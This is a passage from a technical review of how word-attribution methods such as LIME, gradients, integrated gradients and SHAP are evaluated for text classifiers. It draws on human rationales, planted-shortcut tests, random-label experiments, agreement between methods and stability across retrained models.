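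The study compared four kinds of explanation. LIME and Anchors each explained the prediction for a single review, with Anchors giving a short if-then rule. The other two were simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, that approximated the whole classifier. Users classified reviews with and without an explanation while the software timed them. They also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and picked the explanation they trusted most.

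| Explanation | Satisfaction | Trust votes (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 |

Anchors scored best on usefulness, which Cesarini and colleagues judged by response time, but only one person trusted it most. The usefulness result is limited because a faster answer is not necessarily correct. The comments suggest that users trusted explanations whose words seemed relevant to a film review. A logistic regression trained on thousands of reviews will tend to list such words, whether or not they mattered for the review being explained.

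Overlap with marked words is not interchangeable with any of these measures. The study did not collect marks, so we cannot tell from LIME's low ratings whether people would have highlighted its top words.

### What a low score means

A method's top words may overlap little with the human marks because the method is poor, or because it correctly identifies the wrong words that the classifier uses, as LIME did with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) treats human rationales as a tool for exposing such classifiers. Low overlap can also come from flawed marks. Talukdar and colleagues note that some posts have mixed or inconsistent annotations, which even a good explanation cannot match.

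The ambiguity remains even when all methods are tested on the same classifier. If a classifier relies on five words in a review, and only two of them are among the five that people marked, a perfectly faithful method gets a token F1 of 0.4. A method that picks five emotional words from a dictionary, ignoring the classifier, might include four of the marked words and get 0.8. Similarly, on e-SNLI, the embedding-only scores agreed with people better than LIME did. Human agreement can rank methods by faithfulness only to the extent that the classifier uses the words people use, and whether it does is usually what the developer wants to find out.

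*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues against pursuing plausibility at all. People often give explanations to justify themselves or to persuade, but someone reading a model's explanation may only want to understand the decision. On this view, making explanations more convincing is an ethical issue because it serves the explainer's aims and not necessarily the reader's.

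One argument for comparing rationales with the words people mark is that an explanation has to be useful to its readers. According to *UNIREX* (2021), a framework for training rationale extractors, a rationale needs to be both faithful and plausible to be meaningful. Talukdar and colleagues point to content moderators, who use highlighted words to decide borderline cases. A faithful rationale made up of punctuation, word fragments and function words is little help to a moderator with hundreds of posts to review.

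It is less clear whether a method has to trade faithfulness for agreement with human marks. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) reports that a method could score highly on both, but the paper took its reference explanations from GPT-4 rather than human annotators. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three types of highlight and found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human marks in the type that did best overall.

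Both sides of the argument allow human agreement as a second criterion, after faithfulness. When several methods are about equally faithful, a developer who is writing for readers has good reason to choose the one whose rationales those readers can follow. Using human agreement as the first criterion risks picking the method that best hides the classifier's faults.

### A fair comparison

Methods can be compared fairly only if they explain the same classifier. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that attention best matched the words people marked in HateXplain, with a token F1 of 0.60, while LIME did best on posts that mix Hindi and English, with 0.45. But the study lists classification scores by explanation method, so the classifiers appear to differ. If so, a better match could come from the classifier rather than the method.

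The rationales should also have the same length $k$, and the results should include randomly chosen rationales of that length. The annotator groups show how easily a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in agreement.

Annotators' agreement with each other gives a rough ceiling for a method's score. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement on the marked words with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha is 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on a similar Portuguese dataset. Alpha and F1 are on different scales, so a usable ceiling would be the F1 of one annotator's marks against another's. If random picks score 0.22, for example, a token F1 of 0.50 is good when a second annotator scores 0.55 but mediocre when the second annotator scores 0.90. A method can exceed this ceiling when the reference pools several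 people's marks, because pooling removes some individual quirks.

How researchers pool annotators' marks also matters. Muscato and colleagues trained one type of BERT classifier on the words that most annotators had marked, and again on the words that any annotator had marked. The second version scored much higher (0.495 against 0.141) on a measure that counts a match when the extracted and human rationales share at least half of their combined words, but much lower on AUPRC (0.239 against 0.745). A study that reported only one of these measures could have favored either version.

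*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) meets more of these conditions than most. It compares methods with each other and with a random ranking on short patient descriptions, in which certain sentences contain the clinical warning signs. In the cases that the models classified correctly, 55.1–56.1% of occlusion's top words fell inside those sentences, compared with 50.0–52.0% for LIME, 48.2–48.7% for KernelSHAP and 32.5–33.5% for random words. Occlusion's share drops to 53.6–54.7% when wrong predictions are included, as one would expect, since a faithful explanation of a mistake should point to the words that misled the model.

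## Tests in which the researchers know which words the model uses

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of human annotations by deciding in advance which tokens determine the label. They insert an artificial token into some of the training texts, have it determine the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether each attribution method ranks it first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, describes this design as valuable because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human rationales cannot provide.

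### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, built from invented tokens (here called A, B and C) that occur nowhere in the original data. In the *single-token* shortcut, A means label 0 and B means label 1. In the *token-in-context* shortcut, A and B have these meanings only if C also appears. In the *ordered-pair* shortcut, both A and B are present, and whichever comes first decides the label. The last two shortcuts imitate a real fault in classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, which learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself and the order of the words matters.

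To make a synthetic example, the researchers drew a text from the dataset, inserted the planted tokens at random positions and labeled it according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a planted token did not always mean the text was synthetic.

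The researchers did this with three two-label datasets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). They paired each dataset with each of three shortcuts and trained a BERT and an LSTM for each of the nine settings.

A model may not use a planted token because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network can ignore a known correlation in its training data and predict the label from something else. To check for this, Bastings and colleagues tested every model on texts that all contained the shortcut. The models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time. Control models trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

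These checks are weaker for the token-in-context shortcut. Every synthetic test text contains C, so a model that used only A and B would also get 100%. Training should discourage this, because A and B also occur without C in ordinary texts, where they do not predict the label. However, the two accuracy figures do not rule it out.

Another possible problem is that a text's own content often points to the same label as the planted token, so both can influence the prediction. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on texts whose shortcut contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

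They graded each method in two ways. *Precision at k* is the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut (one or two). *Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all of them. With $\text{gt}(x)$ for the planted tokens in text $x$ and $D$ for the set of test texts,

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{gt}(x)|}{k},\qquad \text{rank}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r:\text{gt}(x)\subseteq\text{top}_r(x)\}$$

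A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 for single tokens or 2 for pairs.

### The best method depends on the network

Each cell in the table gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The last column is the unweighted average of the nine values. Integrated gradients uses 100 steps, and LIME uses 3,000 samples in which the unknown-word token replaces removed words.

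| Network | Method | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | **0.98** |
| | Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.42 |
| | Input × gradient | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.44 |
| | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.44 |
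| | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 | 0.36 |
| | LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.61 |
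| | Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | Input × gradient | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 | **0.88** |
| | Integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.84 |
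| | LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.85 |
| | Random | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.05 |

With BERT, the L2 gradient has a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, but with the LSTM its precision is about 0.5 in all six two-token settings. Input times gradient does better with the LSTM. Its precision for the single token on SST2 is 1.00 with the LSTM and 0.29 with BERT. LIME depends least on the network and has the second-best average on both.

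These numbers come from one model checkpoint and one run, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods means little. The gap between 0.98 and 0.42 for two reductions of the same BERT gradients is harder to dismiss, and Atanasova and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for two of their three gradient methods on natural text.

For a pair of tokens, a precision of 0.5 usually means the method found one and missed the other. The missed token may still be fairly near the top of the ranking. For the token in context on IMDB, the LSTM's L2 gradients have a mean rank of 22, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline have a better precision (0.67) but a mean rank of 118. Integrated gradients would be better for a developer who reads only the two top-ranked words, but the L2 gradients would probably be better for one who reads the top 30.

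The signs of the scores explain part of this. Input times gradient has a mean rank of 212 in that setting, worse than the 161 of random scores. A method with no information about a token would not, on average, rank it worse than random scores do, so one of the two tokens must often have had a negative score. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores would move such a token towards the top.

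### Why the mean and the dot product fail on BERT

BERT's first steps suggest why two of its rows in the table are identical. BERT adds position information to each token's embedding and then normalises the resulting vector: it subtracts the average of the components and divides by their standard deviation. The vectors $(1,3)$, $(6,8)$ and $(2,6)$ all become $(-1,1)$. Adding the same number to every component therefore changes nothing later in the network, and neither does multiplying the vector by a positive number. If $x_i$ is the vector just before this step, the derivatives in those two directions must be zero:

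$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ij}}=0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ij}}=0$$

The left-hand sum is $d$ times the mean of the gradient, and the right-hand sum is input times gradient. In exact arithmetic, both scores are zero for every token in every text. The computed scores reflect only rounding error and a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The L2 norm avoids this cancellation because it adds squares.

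Integrated gradients with a zero baseline fail for the same reason. Every point on the straight line from zero to $x_i$ is a scaled copy of $x_i$, so the output stays constant along the line and changes only at the baseline. Averaging over 100 or 1,000 steps gives the same useless ranking as a single step. This matches the results, in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline have the same precision as input times gradient in all nine settings, with either number of steps, and whether the gradient comes from the logit or the probability. With a mask baseline, the line runs in a different direction, and the scores improve.

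This explanation is an inference from BERT's design, not a claim by Bastings and colleagues. It assumes that they took the gradients before the normalisation, but the mean ranks also support it. Rounding errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, which is at the planted tokens, and their signs are close to random. A planted token should therefore rank near the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. The mean rank should then be half the text's length for single tokens and three quarters for pairs, because both tokens in a pair rank near the top only a quarter of the time. On IMDB, the mean gradient has a mean rank of 132 for single tokens and 203 and 206 for pairs. The ratio is about 1.55, close to the predicted 1.5, whereas random scores would give 1.33.

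If this is right, input times gradient does poorly on BERT because of where the software reads the gradient, and the poor results are not evidence against the method in general. Taking the gradient after the normalisation would avoid the problem. The LSTM does not normalise its embeddings, and input times gradient works well there. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the L2 gradient does worse on the LSTM than on BERT because BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

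### Baselines, samples and replacement tokens

The precision of integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline, even where nothing cancels. For BERT and the ordered pair on SST2, precision is 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token. No baseline is best in every test. For the LSTM and the token in context, the zero baseline is better on Toxicity (0.95 against 0.71), and the unknown-word baseline is better on SST2 (0.87 against 0.72).

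Using the probability instead of the logit also lowered precision. With BERT and the mask baseline, single-token precision fell from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity. When the model is nearly certain, the probability barely changes as the logit changes, so most of the path adds almost nothing to the score. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 clearly helped only for BERT's token-in-context shortcuts, and only with probabilities.

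LIME needs enough samples. The table averages its precision over the nine settings for two ways of removing words.

| Network | Removed words | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Replaced by the unknown-word token | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Deleted | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | Replaced by the unknown-word token | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | Deleted | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

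Most of the gain in precision comes within the first 1,000 samples. The additional samples help most with long texts and two-token shortcuts. For the ordered pair on IMDB with BERT, precision rises from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000. This supports the suspicion that the 50 samples Zaman and Belinkov used were too few.

BERT's mask token is a worse replacement than the unknown-word token, averaging 0.78 against 0.83 at 3,000 samples. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. The same problem could affect any deletion test that fills the gaps with mask tokens.

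### Attention when only "a" and "the" matter

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention with words that already belonged to the texts, and added a formal guarantee that the model uses those words. They kept each text's original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A two-label classifier that relies only on the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$, the original content does not help predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from what the researchers change next.

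The researchers took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. It classified more than 97% of 1,000 test reviews correctly, which is practically impossible by chance.

The label depended only on the articles, but a reader would not have guessed this from the attention weights. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

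In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. When the informative articles came first, one model put nearly all its attention on them, but in ten more runs they received an average of 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the informative articles came second, they received 12.0% on average, and the uninformative ones about 12.6%.

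A plausible reason is that the model mixes neighbouring words, as DeYoung and colleagues describe, so attention to a word next to an article can be enough for a correct prediction. The experiment doesn't cover the attention heads of transformers, or attention scaled by its gradient.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from this and similar tests on images that, before analysing a real model, a developer should train one that must use a known feature and do a "dry run" of the chosen method on it.

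### Models with nothing to learn

The reverse experiment gives the model no useful words. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another mixes full stops and commas, and the third shuffles a set of different punctuation marks. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger model of the same type, on 8,000 sequences, using ten seeds for each. The classifiers performed at chance level. Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each of six methods ranked highest in each of 1,000 test sequences.

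If neither the method nor the model were biased toward particular positions or token types, the method's choices would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the token types. The study pools the choices from all ten seeds and measures how far they are from an even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. For positions, random choices would give a distance of about 0.02, while choosing the first token in three quarters of the texts and a random token in the rest would give 0.66.

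Each cell gives the distances for the noun, comma and punctuation datasets. The study lists integrated gradients with and without a final multiplication by the input.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.02 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.05 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.23 |
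| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.56 |
| Input × gradient | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.10 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17 / 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.34 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.11 / 0.21 |

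The plain gradient has the strongest position preference in five of the six columns. It strongly favours the first token with ModernBERT on the comma dataset. On average, ModernBERT's position preferences are weaker than BERT's on two datasets and the same on the third, but its preferences for token types are stronger on all three.

Kamp and colleagues also ran a randomisation test. The ten seeds differed from one another by more than random choices would, with $p<.05$ for every combination of model, method and dataset. This shows that individual models produce systematic patterns, but not that the seeds share one. The evidence for a shared pattern is the pooled distances in the table.

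It is less clear whether these preferences come from the methods or the models. Random labels ensure that no position is useful, but pretraining can still make a model react more strongly to its first token, and a faithful method should then show this. Methods differ on the same model, which suggests that they contribute to the preferences. The models seem to contribute too, because on the punctuation dataset the plain gradient scores 0.44 with BERT and 0.05 with ModernBERT, a difference that a fixed preference of the method could not produce. The paper's title takes this view, although its conclusion attributes the bias mainly to the methods.

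Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the problem. On the punctuation dataset, both scores were between -0.07 and 0.01 for every method, including the plain gradient. (The paper's formulas define the two scores in the usual way, but its prose swaps them.) As with ERASER's two weakest classifiers, values near zero reflect the model more than the explanation.

In a follow-up with real sentences, both models learned almost perfectly to decide whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text joined three sentences of the same class, and the test set contained all six orders of every trio. If position made no difference, each method's top word would fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. With BERT, the top word fell slightly more often in the last sentence. With ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread on causal texts was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and only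 0.01 for LIME. Position preferences therefore seem to persist in a model that has learned its task, but they are much weaker than in the worst random-label cases.

### Whether planted shortcuts are too easy

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they review. But they object that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted correlation than on texts without one. They think such tests can only show whether a method detects known spurious correlations.

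There is evidence that tests with simple cues overstate how well the methods work. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found that, with image classifiers, performance clearly degraded as the model's known reasoning became more complex. In the LSTM tests of Bastings and colleagues, the score for input times gradient on IMDB also fell, from 1.00 to 0.35, when the shortcut needed a second token.

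A planted token also fixes the label by itself, whereas either adjective in "superb moving film" could suggest a positive label. The test therefore has a clear right answer, and methods are unlikely to differ much in which token they rank as important, but it omits the overlapping evidence that makes ordinary reviews hard to explain. If the planted tokens come from outside the original vocabulary, a method could score well by flagging unfamiliar tokens without explaining the prediction.

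Several studies address part of the objection by using real words. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*) tied actors' names to labels in IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2, an older text-generating model, as a classifier. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training texts, but inserting the name tied to the negative label lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The name competes with the rest of the review for influence over the prediction.

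Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well each method's scores separated the shortcut name from neutral names in 1,000 reviews. LIME, with 3,000 samples, and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces that push back to the input tokens in one forward pass. They did not test the L2 gradient, which was the best method for BERT's planted tokens.

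In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) used a shortcut already in the data, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. Replacing each rating with 10 minus its value flipped 34% of BERT's predictions. Integrated gradients ranked a rating among the top five tokens in 78% of 100 reviews, compared with 64% for the gradient and 1.7% for random scores. It is less certain which words the model used than in tests with planted tokens, because the rating may not have decided the predictions that did not flip, which were the majority. Bastings and colleagues add that the study turned gradients into token scores by taking the mean, which is a poor choice for BERT.

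Even when an attribution method finds the right word, a person may not notice it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in reviews and asked nine graduate students to identify them from the highlights. The students' accuracy with integrated gradients was 31.6%.

Natural words can also change the ranking. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "his". They then trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Integrated gradients ranked first for every BERT variant, followed by LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP. On a small attention model trained from scratch, input times gradient did best.

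These results seem to contradict the planted-token results because the two studies score the methods differently. Wilming and colleagues measure the share of a method's total score that falls on the gendered words. Suppose one word in a ten-word sentence is gendered, and a method gives it a score of 0.19 and each of the other nine words 0.09. The method has a precision of 1, because the gendered word ranks first, but a share of only 0.19. Unsigned gradients often spread their scores this way, so they can rank words well but score poorly on this measure. Ranking matters more for extracting a rationale.

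The strongest reply to Madsen and colleagues is that a planted shortcut sets a minimum standard. If a method misses a token that the label depends on entirely, there is little reason to trust it when the evidence is subtler. This counts against the mean gradient and zero-baseline integrated gradients on BERT, at least as Bastings and colleagues computed them. Passing the test shows only that a method can find that kind of shortcut in that kind of network. That may be enough for a developer who suspects a particular fault, such as a model that reacts to names, because the developer can plant names in their own data for the dry run.

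## How far the methods agree with each other and across retrained models

Two attribution methods often rank a text's words very differently, and a single method can change its ranking when the developer retrains the classifier. Some researchers have used a second method as the standard for checking the first, counting similar rankings as confirmation. They did this because ordinary classifiers lack the known answer that planted tokens provide.

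### Correlations between methods

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two ways of approximating Shapley values: Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. It applied them to two classifiers, an LSTM with a single attention layer and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For attention, it used the raw weights in the LSTM and attention rollout in DistilBERT. Two of the datasets contain single texts (SST-2 and IMDb film reviews) and three contain text pairs (MNLI, SNLI and possibly duplicate questions from Quora).

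They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which checks for every pair of tokens in a text whether two methods put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from -1 to 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.43 means that about 71% of the pairs of tokens are in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0.11 means about 55%. The table averages the published correlations by type of task. It leaves out the two pairs of methods that share an algorithm (integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP), as Neely and colleagues do in their averages.

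| Classifier | Comparison | Single texts | Text pairs | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Attribution methods with each other | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | Attention with attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | Attribution methods with each other | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | Attention with attribution methods | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The attribution methods agree well in only one of these settings, the LSTM on single texts, where the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT reaches 0.87 on SST-2. With DistilBERT, agreement is low on both single texts and pairs. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, conclude from the same correlations that methods agree more on single texts than on pairs, but the averages support this only for the LSTM.

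Even closely related methods can disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but with DistilBERT their correlation is between 0.04 and 0.18. A developer who knows only that a tool "uses SHAP" can therefore infer little about which words it will rank highest.

The choice of baseline may account for some of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline, and in the planted-token tests on BERT, integrated gradients worked much worse with that token than with the mask token.

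### The debate about attention

Correlations like these started a long argument about whether attention weights explain anything. Neely and colleagues recount that in 2019 Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of LSTM classifiers with input times gradient and occlusion, found weak correlations, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Jain and Wallace assumed that a faithful explanation must agree with the other methods.

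Other researchers adopted the same test. Mohankumar and colleagues changed how they trained an LSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with integrated gradients. Abnar and Zuidema reported that their way of combining attention across layers correlated better with word removal.

The DistilBERT results make this test hard to defend. Attention agrees more with the attribution methods (0.17) than they do with each other (0.11), so grading the six methods by agreement would mean putting attention first or rejecting all six.

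High agreement is also weak evidence that two methods are right. In the planted-token tests on BERT, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identically poor precision because the same cancellation affected both.

Low agreement is more informative, but only if each text has one correct ranking. The share of token pairs that two rankings put in opposite order behaves like a distance, so two rankings that are far apart cannot both be close to the correct one. If two methods' rankings of a text have a correlation of $\tau$, at least one of them has a correlation of at most $(1+\tau)/2$ with the correct ranking. For a $\tau$ of 0.11, this limit is about 0.55.

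Neely and colleagues doubt that there is one correct ranking of words by importance. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, and several rankings could be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, there may be no correct way to rank one above the other.

Kendall's $\tau$ also gives every pair of tokens the same weight, although a rationale contains only the top few. Suppose two methods rank the same three words highest, in the same order, in a 20-word text and rank the other 17 at random. Their expected $\tau$ is 0.28. In a 100-word text it would be 0.06, even though the two rationales are identical. Neely and colleagues give the real example of a film-review sentence in which nearly every method highlights "technically" but the average correlation is 0.01. Comparing only the top words avoids this problem, but Neely and colleagues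 cite work on text, tables and images that found widespread disagreement among top features too.

Wiegreffe and Pinter, who criticised Jain and Wallace's approach in 2019, suggested testing whether a classifier's accuracy falls when every token gets the same attention weight. Neely and colleagues ran this test on both classifiers. The LSTM's accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points on any dataset. DistilBERT's fell from 77.9% to 59.9% on MNLI and from 87.1% to 77.0% on SNLI, but by only 1 to 2 points on the film reviews. An LSTM that is nearly as accurate with equal weights gains little from giving important words more weight. The low correlations that began the debate may therefore be due more to that kind of network than to attention in general.

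Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop grading explanations by agreement. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. In 2022 they recommended that people check whether the explanations match their intuition, possibly alongside such tests. The earlier advice is safer, because a convincing explanation can pass an intuition check without being faithful.

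### Different tokens, same phrase

Comparing token rankings may overstate how much methods disagree if the methods pick different words from the same phrase. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives a 13-token example in which each method selected its top four tokens. No two methods selected the same four, and together they selected 12 of the 13 tokens. But most methods selected at least one word from "are standing" and one from "are unloading".

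One study compared six attribution methods using DistilBERT on e-SNLI. A parser divided each sentence pair into short phrases, such as noun and verb phrases, which reduced an average of 24.4 tokens to 15.3 units. Comparing phrases instead of tokens reduced the differences between methods.

Part of that gain is due to chance, because there are fewer phrases than tokens to choose from. Two random choices of four tokens out of 24 share 17% of their tokens on average, while two random choices of four phrases out of 15 share 27%. A fair test of agreement on phrases has to subtract the 27% expected by chance.

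In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), Kamp and colleagues show that measured agreement also depends on $k$, the number of tokens compared, and propose choosing $k$ separately for each text. They count a token as important if its score is above the text's average and higher than both its neighbours' scores. This keeps one token from each cluster of high scores, so a long text can have a longer rationale than a short one. They found that methods agreed more on phrases when they chose tokens this way than with a fixed $k$.

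Some of the disagreement is systematic, because the six methods fall into two groups by the kinds of words they select. The first group is integrated gradients, input times gradient, and integrated gradients times input, and about a tenth of their top four tokens are punctuation. The second group is the plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP, which select much the same kinds of words as human annotators do. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, and no comparison within a group did. Kamp and colleagues attribute the frequent selection of punctuation to the methods, because nearly every sentence pair contains two full stops whatever its label. This is consistent with the token-type preferences in the tests with random labels, although the model also influenced those preferences.

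### The same method on a retrained model

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, kept the method fixed and changed the model. They trained classifiers on four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and short biographies) with four pretrained transformers, then retrained each one from a different seed, so that only the new layers on top of the transformer started from different random weights. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and the comparison uses only those texts.

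The measure is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of top tokens, $A$ and $B$, each containing a quarter of the text:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Random sets of that size would score about 0.14. Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random weights. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and transformer. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. All three gradient methods use the L2 norm.

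| Method | Two training seeds | Trained model and copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.68 means the two sets share roughly four in five of their tokens, and 0.56 means they share a little over seven in ten. Retraining therefore changes a noticeable part of the rationale but leaves most of it in place.

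The right-hand column is more worrying for the gradient methods, because the plain gradient's top tokens overlap as much with those of a model that has lost its task-specific layers as with those of a retrained model. For KernelSHAP, the overlap differs clearly between the two cases.

Zafar and colleagues call the copy "untrained", but it keeps the whole transformer, including any layers they had fine-tuned. Overlap between the rankings could therefore faithfully reflect what the transformer responds to. Even so, a ranking that stays the same when the task-specific layers are randomized is little evidence of how the model learned this task.

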